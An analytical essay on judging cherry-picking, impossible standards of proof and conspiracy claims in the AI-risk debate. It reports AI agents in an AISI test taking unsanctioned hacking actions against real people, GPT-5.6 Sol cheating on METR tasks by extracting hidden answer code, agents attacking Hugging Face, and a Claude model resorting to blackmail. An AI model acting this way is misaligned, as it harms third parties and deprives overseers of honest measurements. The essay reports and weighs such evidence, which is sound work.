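| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. The 92% figure does not show this rate. Pooling can also make a model look worse than it was. The headline of Moon's Engadget article, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), gives the two companies equal prominence, although the OpenAI model accounted for one run and two actions.

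Even one in five is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. Risk sceptics can fairly point to all of this, but they should add that the agent sometimes behaved the same way even when it had the instructions it needed.

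The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts it had set up, which later agents found and used. The ten runs are therefore not independent, so the usual formula for a margin of error would not apply.

The test shows that agents can do this without anyone telling them to deceive people. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and its investigation found no real-world harm. The test also suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to the behaviour than the other models, which a later experiment supports. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure does not measure how often a run reaches that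 point, though it would make a frightening headline.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR publishes what is probably the best-known graph of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it. The graph plots each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

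In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
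- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

Someone who thinks progress is stalling would pick 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and below Claude Mythos. Someone who thinks AI will soon do months of work unaided would pick 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. The 71-hour figure is too poorly measured to be a sensible compromise. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

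The one real advantage of the 11.3-hour figure is that METR did not invent the rule behind it for this model, so a writer who always follows METR's standard rule is not choosing the figure for the answer it gives. Leaving out the interval, or METR's statement that none of the three figures is a robust measurement, would still mislead readers. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which is a further reason to doubt the two larger figures.

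A full account would include all three figures, the scoring rule behind each, and the fact that METR trusted none of them. It would also include METR's overall judgement, based on other test scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It would report the cheating as a separate finding. A risk proponent can cite the cheating as evidence that the model breaks rules, but cannot then quote the 270 hours as though the model had reached that figure without cheating.

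The choice of success rate also matters. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons were roughly five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An enthusiast would quote the longer figure and a capability sceptic the shorter one.

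Both figures come from one curve. METR fits a logistic function to each model's results, which in terms of task length can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives a horizon of h × 0.25^(1/b). For GPT-5, a b of about 0.81 turns 2 hours 17 minutes into 25 minutes. The 80% figure is therefore not a second, independent measurement. In a note from January 2026, published by METR (2026), one of the main authors of the original paper points out an odd consequence. If a model gets better at the hard tasks that it completes only a fifth of the time, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall. A sceptic who cited the fall as a sign of decline would be citing an improvement.

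Other thresholds make progress look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the same forum, measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people, since people fail at long tasks too. It finds that this length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is reasonable, and so is requiring 80% reliability, but a reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell whether the writer chose it for the reasoning behind it or for its size.

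### A complaint against each side

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the cherry-picking complaint against risk proponents. He criticises METR's graph and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Naam argues that tests a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He calls this a sort of selection bias, but does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. In data from inside the companies, models managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for flawed tasks. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

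METR had conceded much of this ten months earlier. According to the January note, METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. Companies also train their models on automatically marked tasks, so it is hard to build an automatically marked test that does not overstate performance in real work. The note still defended the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, but not the exact horizon of any one model.

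METR has also changed its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and some require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

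METR publishes the limits of its graph next to the graph, so it is not cherry-picking. People who repost the graph as proof that AI is about to replace office workers come much closer to cherry-picking. They should know that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because METR says so on its own page.

Naam's figures also need care. The 33 and the 41 compare the companies' data with extrapolations from another index of capability, not with horizons that METR measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. In 2025, a forum user replying to the GPT-5 figures called the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which projected four hours by the end of that year. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows the 80% horizon reaching four hours in early 2026, soon after the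 scenario's date, which weakens the forum user's argument.

Complaints against risk sceptics are often about emphasis, like Mounk's objection to press coverage of chatbots. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more specific complaint in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He argues that people who say AI progress has not sped up can make that case only if they look at public models alone, and that it fails once they include the models Anthropic has not released.

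His evidence is a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though it was very unsure of that number.

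Mowshowitz names no one, and he calls the sceptics' claim valid on the public evidence. The people he is answering were capability sceptics on this point, whatever they thought about catastrophe. They had not cherry-picked, because the contrary data were internal to Anthropic. A sceptic who repeats the claim now without mentioning the study has less excuse.

Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up but says that, on the public record, much of this was the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it acknowledges that its index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

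A risk proponent could cite a much more dramatic number from the same study. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company.

### What a scorer would need

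A scorer needs the full body of evidence before marking anyone down for cherry-picking, because otherwise he cannot see what the speaker left out. Outside scorers don't have it for the Anthropic study. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR's published time horizons are also incomplete, and METR warns readers not to treat them as a full record of the most capable models.

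The scorer also needs a selection rule that someone fixed before seeing the results, such as counting every run separately for each model or treating all cheating as failure. Without one, he will count anything missing that he considers important as an omission, and his verdict will depend on his own view of AI.

AISI's test is unusually easy to score because the institute published the total number of runs, the split between models and the test conditions. Outsiders rarely get that much information, and even with it they would have to read most of the first-order evidence before they could use the mark. Asking how many cases a figure comes from is quicker and exposes both the "19 actions" and the "112 of 122". It does not help with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose three horizons come from the same set of tests and differ only in how METR treated the cheating.

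## Demanding impossible proof

Asking for more evidence is usually reasonable, so the checklists count it against a speaker only when nobody could meet the demand. *A history of FLICC* (Cook, 2020) defines impossible expectations as "demanding unrealistic standards of certainty before acting on the science". People can disagree about which standards are unrealistic. Under a stricter definition, a demand is impossible when the evidence could not exist even if the claim were true.

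An outsider can apply that definition without knowing who is right, by asking whether, if the claim were true, anyone could produce the proof the speaker demands. In *Denialism*, Diethelm and McKee mention people who reject climate change because nobody kept accurate temperature records before the invention of the thermometer. Those records would be missing whether or not the planet was warming, so their absence is no evidence either way.

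Philip Morris's proposed rule for epidemiology, which dismissed odds ratios of 2 or less, fails the same test less obviously. If secondhand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by 30%, even a perfect study of unlimited size would find an odds ratio of only about 1.3, which the rule would dismiss. No epidemiological body would agree to the rule, and Philip Morris eventually scaled back its campaign.

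A high standard of proof differs from an impossible one because a true claim can meet it. Particle physicists announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce a signal that strong less than about once in 3.5 million tries, and the evidence for the Higgs boson met that standard in 2012.

Researchers can also build an impossible standard into a study's design. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, describes a 2001 experiment on maize that carried a toxin against rootworms. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that ate it had died. In the next experiment, the industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for them. Miller accepts that scientists may use different standards of evidence, but not a standard they know will probably rule out a particular result. He also objects to standards that are too low.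 Scientists usually accept a result if chance would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. A limit of 4.6% or 6% would have worked as well, he writes, but 45% would let through results barely better than chance.

### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Some risk sceptics demand impossible proof. Yampolskiy repeats remarks that Stuart Russell collected from AI researchers, including the claim that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. The record up to today would look the same if AI were going to cause human extinction in 2040, and afterwards nobody would be left to correct it. Yampolskiy also quotes Baum's warning that the world "cannot afford to prove that superintelligence would be catastrophic".

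More careful sceptics ask for less. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the case for expecting extinction. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They grant that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for a theory with testable predictions about earlier systems, which is a high standard but a possible one.

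Yampolskiy puts the burden on AI developers to prove that a system is safe and secure whatever its capability, whatever it learns, and wherever and however long people use it. He admits that this is "a very high standard to meet". He writes that it is already impractical to show that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, and that doing the same for a much more capable agent seems harder still. His standard is impossible by the definition above, because even a developer whose system really was safe could not prove it.

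His fallback is far too weak. He writes that the best anyone can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", and a system that behaved safely one time in a thousand would pass. Aviation authorities set a standard between that and proof that an airliner will never crash. They ask manufacturers to show that failures that would destroy the aircraft are extremely improbable, which usually means less than one in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can do this because they test the parts and know a good deal about how failures combine. Nobody knows how to calculate a comparable figure for an AI agent. That is a good reason to worry about such agents, but a regulator who insisted on the figure today would in effect be banning them.

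Yampolskiy might accept that outcome, since he suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence. He would be clearer if he argued for the moratorium directly.

In law, the burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Drug companies bear this burden, so an untested drug stays off the market. Software companies mostly do not, and Yampolskiy points out that users have to click "Agree" on terms in which the seller disclaims all responsibility. Moving the burden to AI developers would change what they may do while the evidence is inconclusive. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

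### How much evidence justifies action

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot decide whether evidence is strong enough without considering how serious a mistake would be. They should be much surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

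The same reasoning gives a rule for action. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a certain precaution, L the loss the catastrophe would cause, and C the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay C whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. The precaution pays if C is less than p × L, and dividing both sides by L gives

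p > C/L

To justify a precaution, the evidence only has to show that the probability of a catastrophe is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent, even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

Suppose a regulator and an investor are both considering a long pause in training more powerful AI systems, to prevent human extinction.

- The regulator expects the pause to cost $8 trillion in lost output. She counts future generations as well as people alive today, and puts the loss at $800,000 trillion. Her threshold is 8/800,000, or 1 in 100,000.
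- The investor expects AI to bring rapid growth and cures for major diseases, so he puts the cost of the pause at $400 trillion. He counts only the 8 billion people now alive, at $1 million each, which makes the loss $8,000 trillion. His threshold is 400/8,000, or 1 in 20.

If the regulator and the investor both put the probability of extinction at 1%, her expected loss is $8,000 trillion, a thousand times what she thinks the pause would cost. His is $80 trillion, a fifth of what he thinks the pause would cost. She is appalled that he would do nothing about a 4% chance of extinction. He complains that she would lift the pause only if developers showed that the chance was below 0.001%, which no test of a new technology could establish. Both calculated correctly, and neither is in denial or alarmist.

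New evidence also matters more to the investor than to the regulator. If the investor raised his estimate from 1% to 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, he would start to support the pause, while the regulator would support it at either figure.

The rule assumes that the precaution removes all of the risk. If it removes only a fraction r, it prevents an expected loss of r × p × L, and the threshold rises to C/(rL). A pause that one country observed and others ignored might remove a tenth of the risk. The investor's threshold would then be 50% and the regulator's 1 in 10,000. If the pause gave the lead to less careful developers, it would increase the risk, and no value of p would justify it.

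The rule's other assumptions are open to dispute. It treats a 1% chance of losing a hundred lives as equal to the certain loss of one, though many people would give more weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. It measures cost and loss in the same unit, but nobody knows how to put a price on extinction. It also treats the choice as now or never, which leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, a sensible choice if clear warnings will come in time but a reckless one if they won't.

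The loss must also be finite. Yampolskiy writes that if one multiplies even the tiniest probability of superintelligence by "the infinite value of the Universe", the mathematics seems to count against scepticism. But an infinite loss makes the threshold zero, which would justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster. He also says elsewhere in the paper that safe superintelligence might solve all the other existential threats. Delaying it could then cause an infinite loss too, and the threshold would be infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. His precautionary principle has a similar defect, because it calls for action even when the harm is unlikely and the causal link weak, but does not mention the downsides of acting.

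An outsider who hears someone demand strong evidence should therefore ask what that person thinks would be lost by taking the precaution and how much it would reduce the risk. A sceptic who has a sensible answer is not demanding impossible proof, even if he sets a high standard of evidence.

### When dissent does harm

Inductive risk is also the basis of an attempt to say when dissent damages science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, start from an offer of $10,000 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, to scientists whose results contradicted a report by the UN's climate panel. They argue that neither the wish for a particular result nor a financial motive is enough to make dissent harmful, because good scientists often have both. They propose four conditions instead. Dissent from a hypothesis impedes knowledge if all of these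 hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research guards against risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different parties.

Their discussion of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical, shows how the conditions work. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government found a link with harm, while none of those funded by industry did. Bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles oestrogen, but some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This made the studies less likely to raise a false alarm, which would have hurt manufacturers, and more likely to miss real harm, which would have hurt the public. It also broke an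 explicit convention in toxicology to use animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

In the AI dispute, the hypothesis would be that advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction. That hypothesis clearly meets the condition about severe consequences, but so would any prediction of doom, however implausible, because the condition depends on what is predicted and not on the evidence for it.

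The comparison fails on the condition about research standards. Toxicologists know which rats respond to oestrogen, but people who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have no agreed method and no record of past cases to check one against. So neither a sceptic who says 0.1% nor a proponent who says 90% breaks a convention. Much risk scepticism is not research, and Barnett and colleagues report no experiment that could break a rule. Standards are more advanced for tests of existing systems, such as METR's rule that cheating counts as failure, though one organisation's rule is not yet a convention of the whole field. A company that tested its agents only where they had no opportunity to misbehave, and then announced that they had not, would be doing something close to choosing rats that do not respond to oestrogen.

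The condition about favouring producers fits some risk sceptics, such as Andreessen, who opposes regulation, but not others, such as Bender, who wants more of it.

The condition that the risks fall on different parties mostly fails for extinction, since the executives would die too. A false alarm would also harm the public as well as the companies if it delayed useful medicines. The condition fits smaller harms better. If a company releases a careless agent, it keeps the revenue, while strangers whose computers the agent breaks into suffer much of the damage.

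Biddle and Leuschner's account therefore does not show that scepticism about extinction is harmful. Such scepticism could still do harm, because their conditions are meant to be sufficient for dissent to be harmful, not necessary.

In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann make the main published objection, that the usual criteria for harmful dissent are flawed. According to Miller, they argue that Biddle and Leuschner's account misses some of the clearest examples. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, work against the interests of drug companies, so they do not favour producers over the public. Even climate denial helps fossil fuel companies but hurts makers of alternative energy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, because one side discards as noise what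 the other regards as signal.

Others have tried to repair the account. Miller replaces the conditions about producers with a requirement that the risks of dissent fall fairly across society, and leaves the question of fairness to ethicists and politics. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps the four conditions but treats them as matters of degree and weighs them together. Under his version, scepticism about AI extinction would score high on severity and low on broken standards, and someone would have to judge how much each counts. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) drops severe consequences and hidden agendas as tests, and looks instead for skewed research that its backers publicise effectively. But research is skewed only relative to some accepted way of doing it, so this version also needs the standards that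 the AI dispute lacks.

### Could anything refute the prediction of doom?

Barnett and colleagues accuse risk proponents of making claims that no evidence could contradict. The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint famous by arguing that a scientific theory has to rule something out. Barnett and colleagues direct it at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will acquire preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

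The title's claim could in principle be disproved if someone built a superintelligence and people survived. But if the claim is true, that experiment would kill the people who ran it. Barnett and colleagues therefore ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems, and say that if it predicts nothing, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems in an online appendix. Their six examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion and suicide. They write that this is just what their theory predicts. But they call a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its real motives, because its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, who might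 be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

Giving bad behaviour more weight than good can be legitimate. Suppose that a chatbot with alien preferences would misbehave in 5% of conversations and a well-meaning one in 1%. One bad conversation then favours the alien theory by 5 to 1, while one good conversation favours the well-meaning theory by only 99 to 95. But a hundred good conversations in a row would favour the well-meaning theory by about 60 to 1 if each were independent evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that the conversations are not independent, because the same training produced all of them and none shows how the system would act once it had power. But they then need to say which behaviour, in which situations, would count against their view.

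Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They argue that all six examples are distinctly human and so support a theory of "human drives". But humans can be generous or murderous, so that theory also fits almost any behaviour, and their essay includes no observation that would make them abandon it. They also wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were not trying to kill anyone, and their apparent motive, to learn how a test scored them, resembles the "reward hacking" that the essay lists among plausible risks. Either side could fit the attack into its theory afterwards.

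Defenders of the book reply that success with weak systems does not settle the matter because, however much engineers learn beforehand, their methods must work the first time a system could defeat them. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between systems that could do this and those that could not. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can correct its faults. Part of this disagreement is testable. Barnett and colleagues gain support if faults that developers fix in one generation of systems stay fixed in more capable ones, while Yudkowsky and Soares gain support if the faults return in forms that are harder to detect.

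Another reply is that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. This is correct, but great confidence in such a claim is seldom justified. The reply is therefore a better defence for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% than for Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of it.

Some risk proponents have said in advance what evidence would count for or against their views. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, recorded their probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1, but it is hardly evidence about whether such systems would kill anyone.

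The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration addressed the risk more directly. One of the questions its participants found most informative was whether, before 2030, evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants said that a "no" would lower their estimates of the risk, so their view was falsifiable, though for most of them no single answer would have changed the estimate much.

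### Moved goalposts and revised forecasts

People who change their standard of proof after seeing a result may be dodging the result, or they may have learned something from it. An outsider can check whether they stated the original standard beforehand and whether they concede anything when a result meets it.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people but hard for machines. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet appeared to move the goalposts when he said the same day that o3 was not artificial general intelligence, and again three months later when the ARC Prize, which he had co-founded, released a harder version.

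The dates are mostly evidence against the charge that Chollet moved the goalposts. About two weeks before the o3 result, the ARC Prize had published a report that described weaknesses in the original puzzles and announced plans for a second version. Chollet also conceded that o3 was a real advance. He then proposed a new criterion, that general intelligence will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He stated this criterion alongside the score, so it cannot justify his verdict on o3, but critics can hold him to it for later systems. A commentator would have moved the goalposts if they had promised that a pass on ARC-AGI would prove general intelligence, then stopped mentioning the test once o3 passed.

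Forecasters face the same suspicion when they change a date. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. That December it released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. The group said the date moved mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

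The group had published some of its doubts in advance, since the forecast that accompanied the scenario in April already included median dates after 2027. The scenario's own page also says that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, but this note is weaker evidence because they added it in November. The revision looks like honest updating because the group published both models and gave its reason for the change, which lets readers judge that reason. But a forecaster who can always add three years risks very little, so readers should also ask which result, by which date, would make him give up the forecast.

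## Accusations of conspiracy and hidden interests

The FLICC checklist includes claims of a conspiracy as a sign of denial, but the tobacco companies that helped inspire it did conspire. An outsider who applied this criterion mechanically would count it against the historians who exposed the companies.

Conspiracy framing is a useful mark of denialism or alarmism only if it is defined narrowly, as attributing what opponents say to a secret, coordinated plan without evidence of that plan. This definition excludes documented collusion, because the evidence exists, and ordinary conflicts of interest, which need neither a plan nor secrecy. Someone who works for an AI company has a reason to think well of it, and a critic can point that out without alleging coordination.

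### What to ask an accuser

An outsider can put three questions to anyone who alleges a plot:

- Who did what, and when? Readers can check a claim about a named person or company, but hardly one about "the industry" or "the doomers".
- What record is there? Minutes, payments and testimony count. The fact that somebody benefits does not, because somebody benefits from almost any outcome.
- What would make the accuser give the claim up? If a denial proves the cover-up and an admission proves the plot, nothing would.

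The historian Naomi Oreskes can answer all three questions about tobacco. In *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, she describes four prominent Cold War physicists who attacked both climate science and the research on smoking. She and her co-author identified the men and read their papers in archives. From those papers, Oreskes found that the physicists acted mainly from ideology, because they feared that regulation would lead step by step to the loss of freedom. Anyone who "followed the money" would have concluded instead that they did it for pay.

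Specific accusations also let other people find mistakes. Oreskes says in the interview that the tobacco industry created and wholly funded Citizens for Fire Safety. A 2012 Chicago Tribune investigation traced the group's money to three makers of flame retardants. The mistake does little harm to her case, and readers can catch it only because she named the group.

Oreskes became suspicious before she had seen any documents, because the physicists were working outside their field and raised their scientific questions in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Fortune* instead of in scientific journals. An outsider could notice both. In the AI dispute, however, the choice of venue gives very little reason for suspicion, because both proponents and sceptics argue in newspapers, podcasts and popular books, and companies publish much of their research on their own websites.

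### Scepticism with another purpose

Seth Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicized scepticism, which has some other aim, such as stopping a regulation. One person can voice politicized scepticism alone, so the distinction does not require a conspiracy. Baum accepts that both motives may lie behind a single statement. His distinction shares a weakness with the usual definition of denialism, which is that outsiders can seldom see a speaker's purpose.

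Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, looked for politicised doubt about superintelligence and found much less of it than in the dispute over climate change. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and most did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. One sceptic, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, apologised for including a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading risk proponent, to Donald Trump. Of 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed concerns about its risks.

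Baum found hints that some AI researchers played down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding before when grand predictions failed. The British research council, for example, slashed its support after a critical report in 1973. Baum also mentioned the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose arguments he considered poorly informed, and two executives, Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. He admitted that Pinker's motives were undocumented and that an observer's explanation of Zuckerberg's motives might be conjecture.

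He expected politicized scepticism to grow if AI became very profitable and regulation threatened the profits. It would grow more easily because companies could exploit honest doubts that already existed, many of the experts would themselves lose from restrictions, and some of the companies controlled the media through which the public would hear about the risk. The uncertainty would also last, since nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic.

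By 2026, most of these conditions held, and the industry was spending heavily on politics. In August 2025, Andreessen's venture capital firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

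The companies also disagreed about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, Nvidia led dozens of firms in a campaign to defend them. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter against a ban, that OpenAI and Google signed later, and that Anthropic did not sign. According to *A big week for AI denialism*, an issue of the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI had also reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. Casey Newton, the technology journalist whose column opens the issue, thinks the alliance Nvidia formed is mostly a lobbying effort.

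This spending and lobbying show that companies have the motive and the means Baum described, but much of it does not fit his definition. A donation to a candidate is not a public statement of doubt. The open letter argued that open models help defenders against hackers, but it also conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release it. The tobacco companies made no such admissions in their public statements in the 1950s. To show politicized scepticism, an accuser would need something like a memo in which a company planned to spread doubts it did not share.

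### Two comparisons with tobacco

Critics of the AI companies compare them to the tobacco industry in two ways that are nearly opposite.

One comparison presents AI companies as sowing doubt about harm. A host of Your Undivided Attention, a podcast produced by a non-profit that warns about AI, recalled that when employees left OpenAI and spoke publicly about their safety concerns, the company answered that it believed in a "science-based approach" to AI risk. The host took this as a way to make the former employees look like science fiction fans. Oreskes was more cautious. She said the phrase made her a little nervous because it could be an excuse to delay regulation, but she would need to know who had used it and what they meant.

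Her own comparison was mainly with the chemical industry, which fought regulation while withholding what it knew about harm. She also described a way to act without waiting for certainty. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, set dates for its members to review the evidence, when they could tighten or loosen the rules. Anyone who says that more research is needed before governments regulate AI could similarly be asked whether they would accept modest rules now with a fixed date for review. A company that only wanted delay would have no reason to welcome the review date. An honest sceptic might also refuse, if he thought even modest rules would do harm, but he could give that reason openly.

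In the other comparison, AI companies exaggerate a distant danger to draw attention away from present ones. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this comparison in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. He begins with cigarette makers, who decided in 1953 to call for more evidence instead of directly fighting the findings about smoking. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic. When politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, he writes, the executives began to talk about the end of civilisation, which made present harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control their creations.

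He relies mostly on timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training new language models, and none of the executives who signed kept to it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He adds that Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

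The dates fit less well than he suggests. Musk had been warning about superintelligence since 2014, and Altman wrote in 2015 that it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, years before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The failure of the call for a pause shows inconsistency in Musk, who signed it and started his own AI company the same year, but not in Altman or Amodei, who did not sign. The Act that passed in 2024 also gave the makers of the most capable general-purpose models duties that were not in the original proposal, so any companies that had hoped to escape regulation by talking about future systems did not entirely succeed.

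Kayser-Bril accuses the executives of opportunism, not conspiracy. He mentions the possibility of a secret meeting in 2023 but thinks it more likely that they saw how powerful the story was and used it. An accusation of opportunism needs less evidence than one of collusion. It also implies that companies will play down present harms and play up future ones.

Nothing an AI company said could prove wrong a reader who accepted both comparisons without that detail. The reader would see a company that called the risk small as sowing doubt and one that called it large as creating a distraction. Baum had foreseen that companies might do either. He compared insincere concern about superintelligence to greenwashing, in which a polluter advertises its care for the environment.

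### When an interest points both ways

Oreskes advises people to ask who benefits from a claim, though she admits that some use the question in a hostile way. The question worked well for climate change because the interests were lopsided. Climate scientists earn the same salary whether or not they find that warming is serious, while fossil fuel companies stood to gain trillions of dollars from inaction. Her host applied the same reasoning to AI by comparing what people earn from warning about it with the trillions that AI companies could make. That comparison defends a small non-profit fairly well, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about AI while also hoping to make those trillions themselves.

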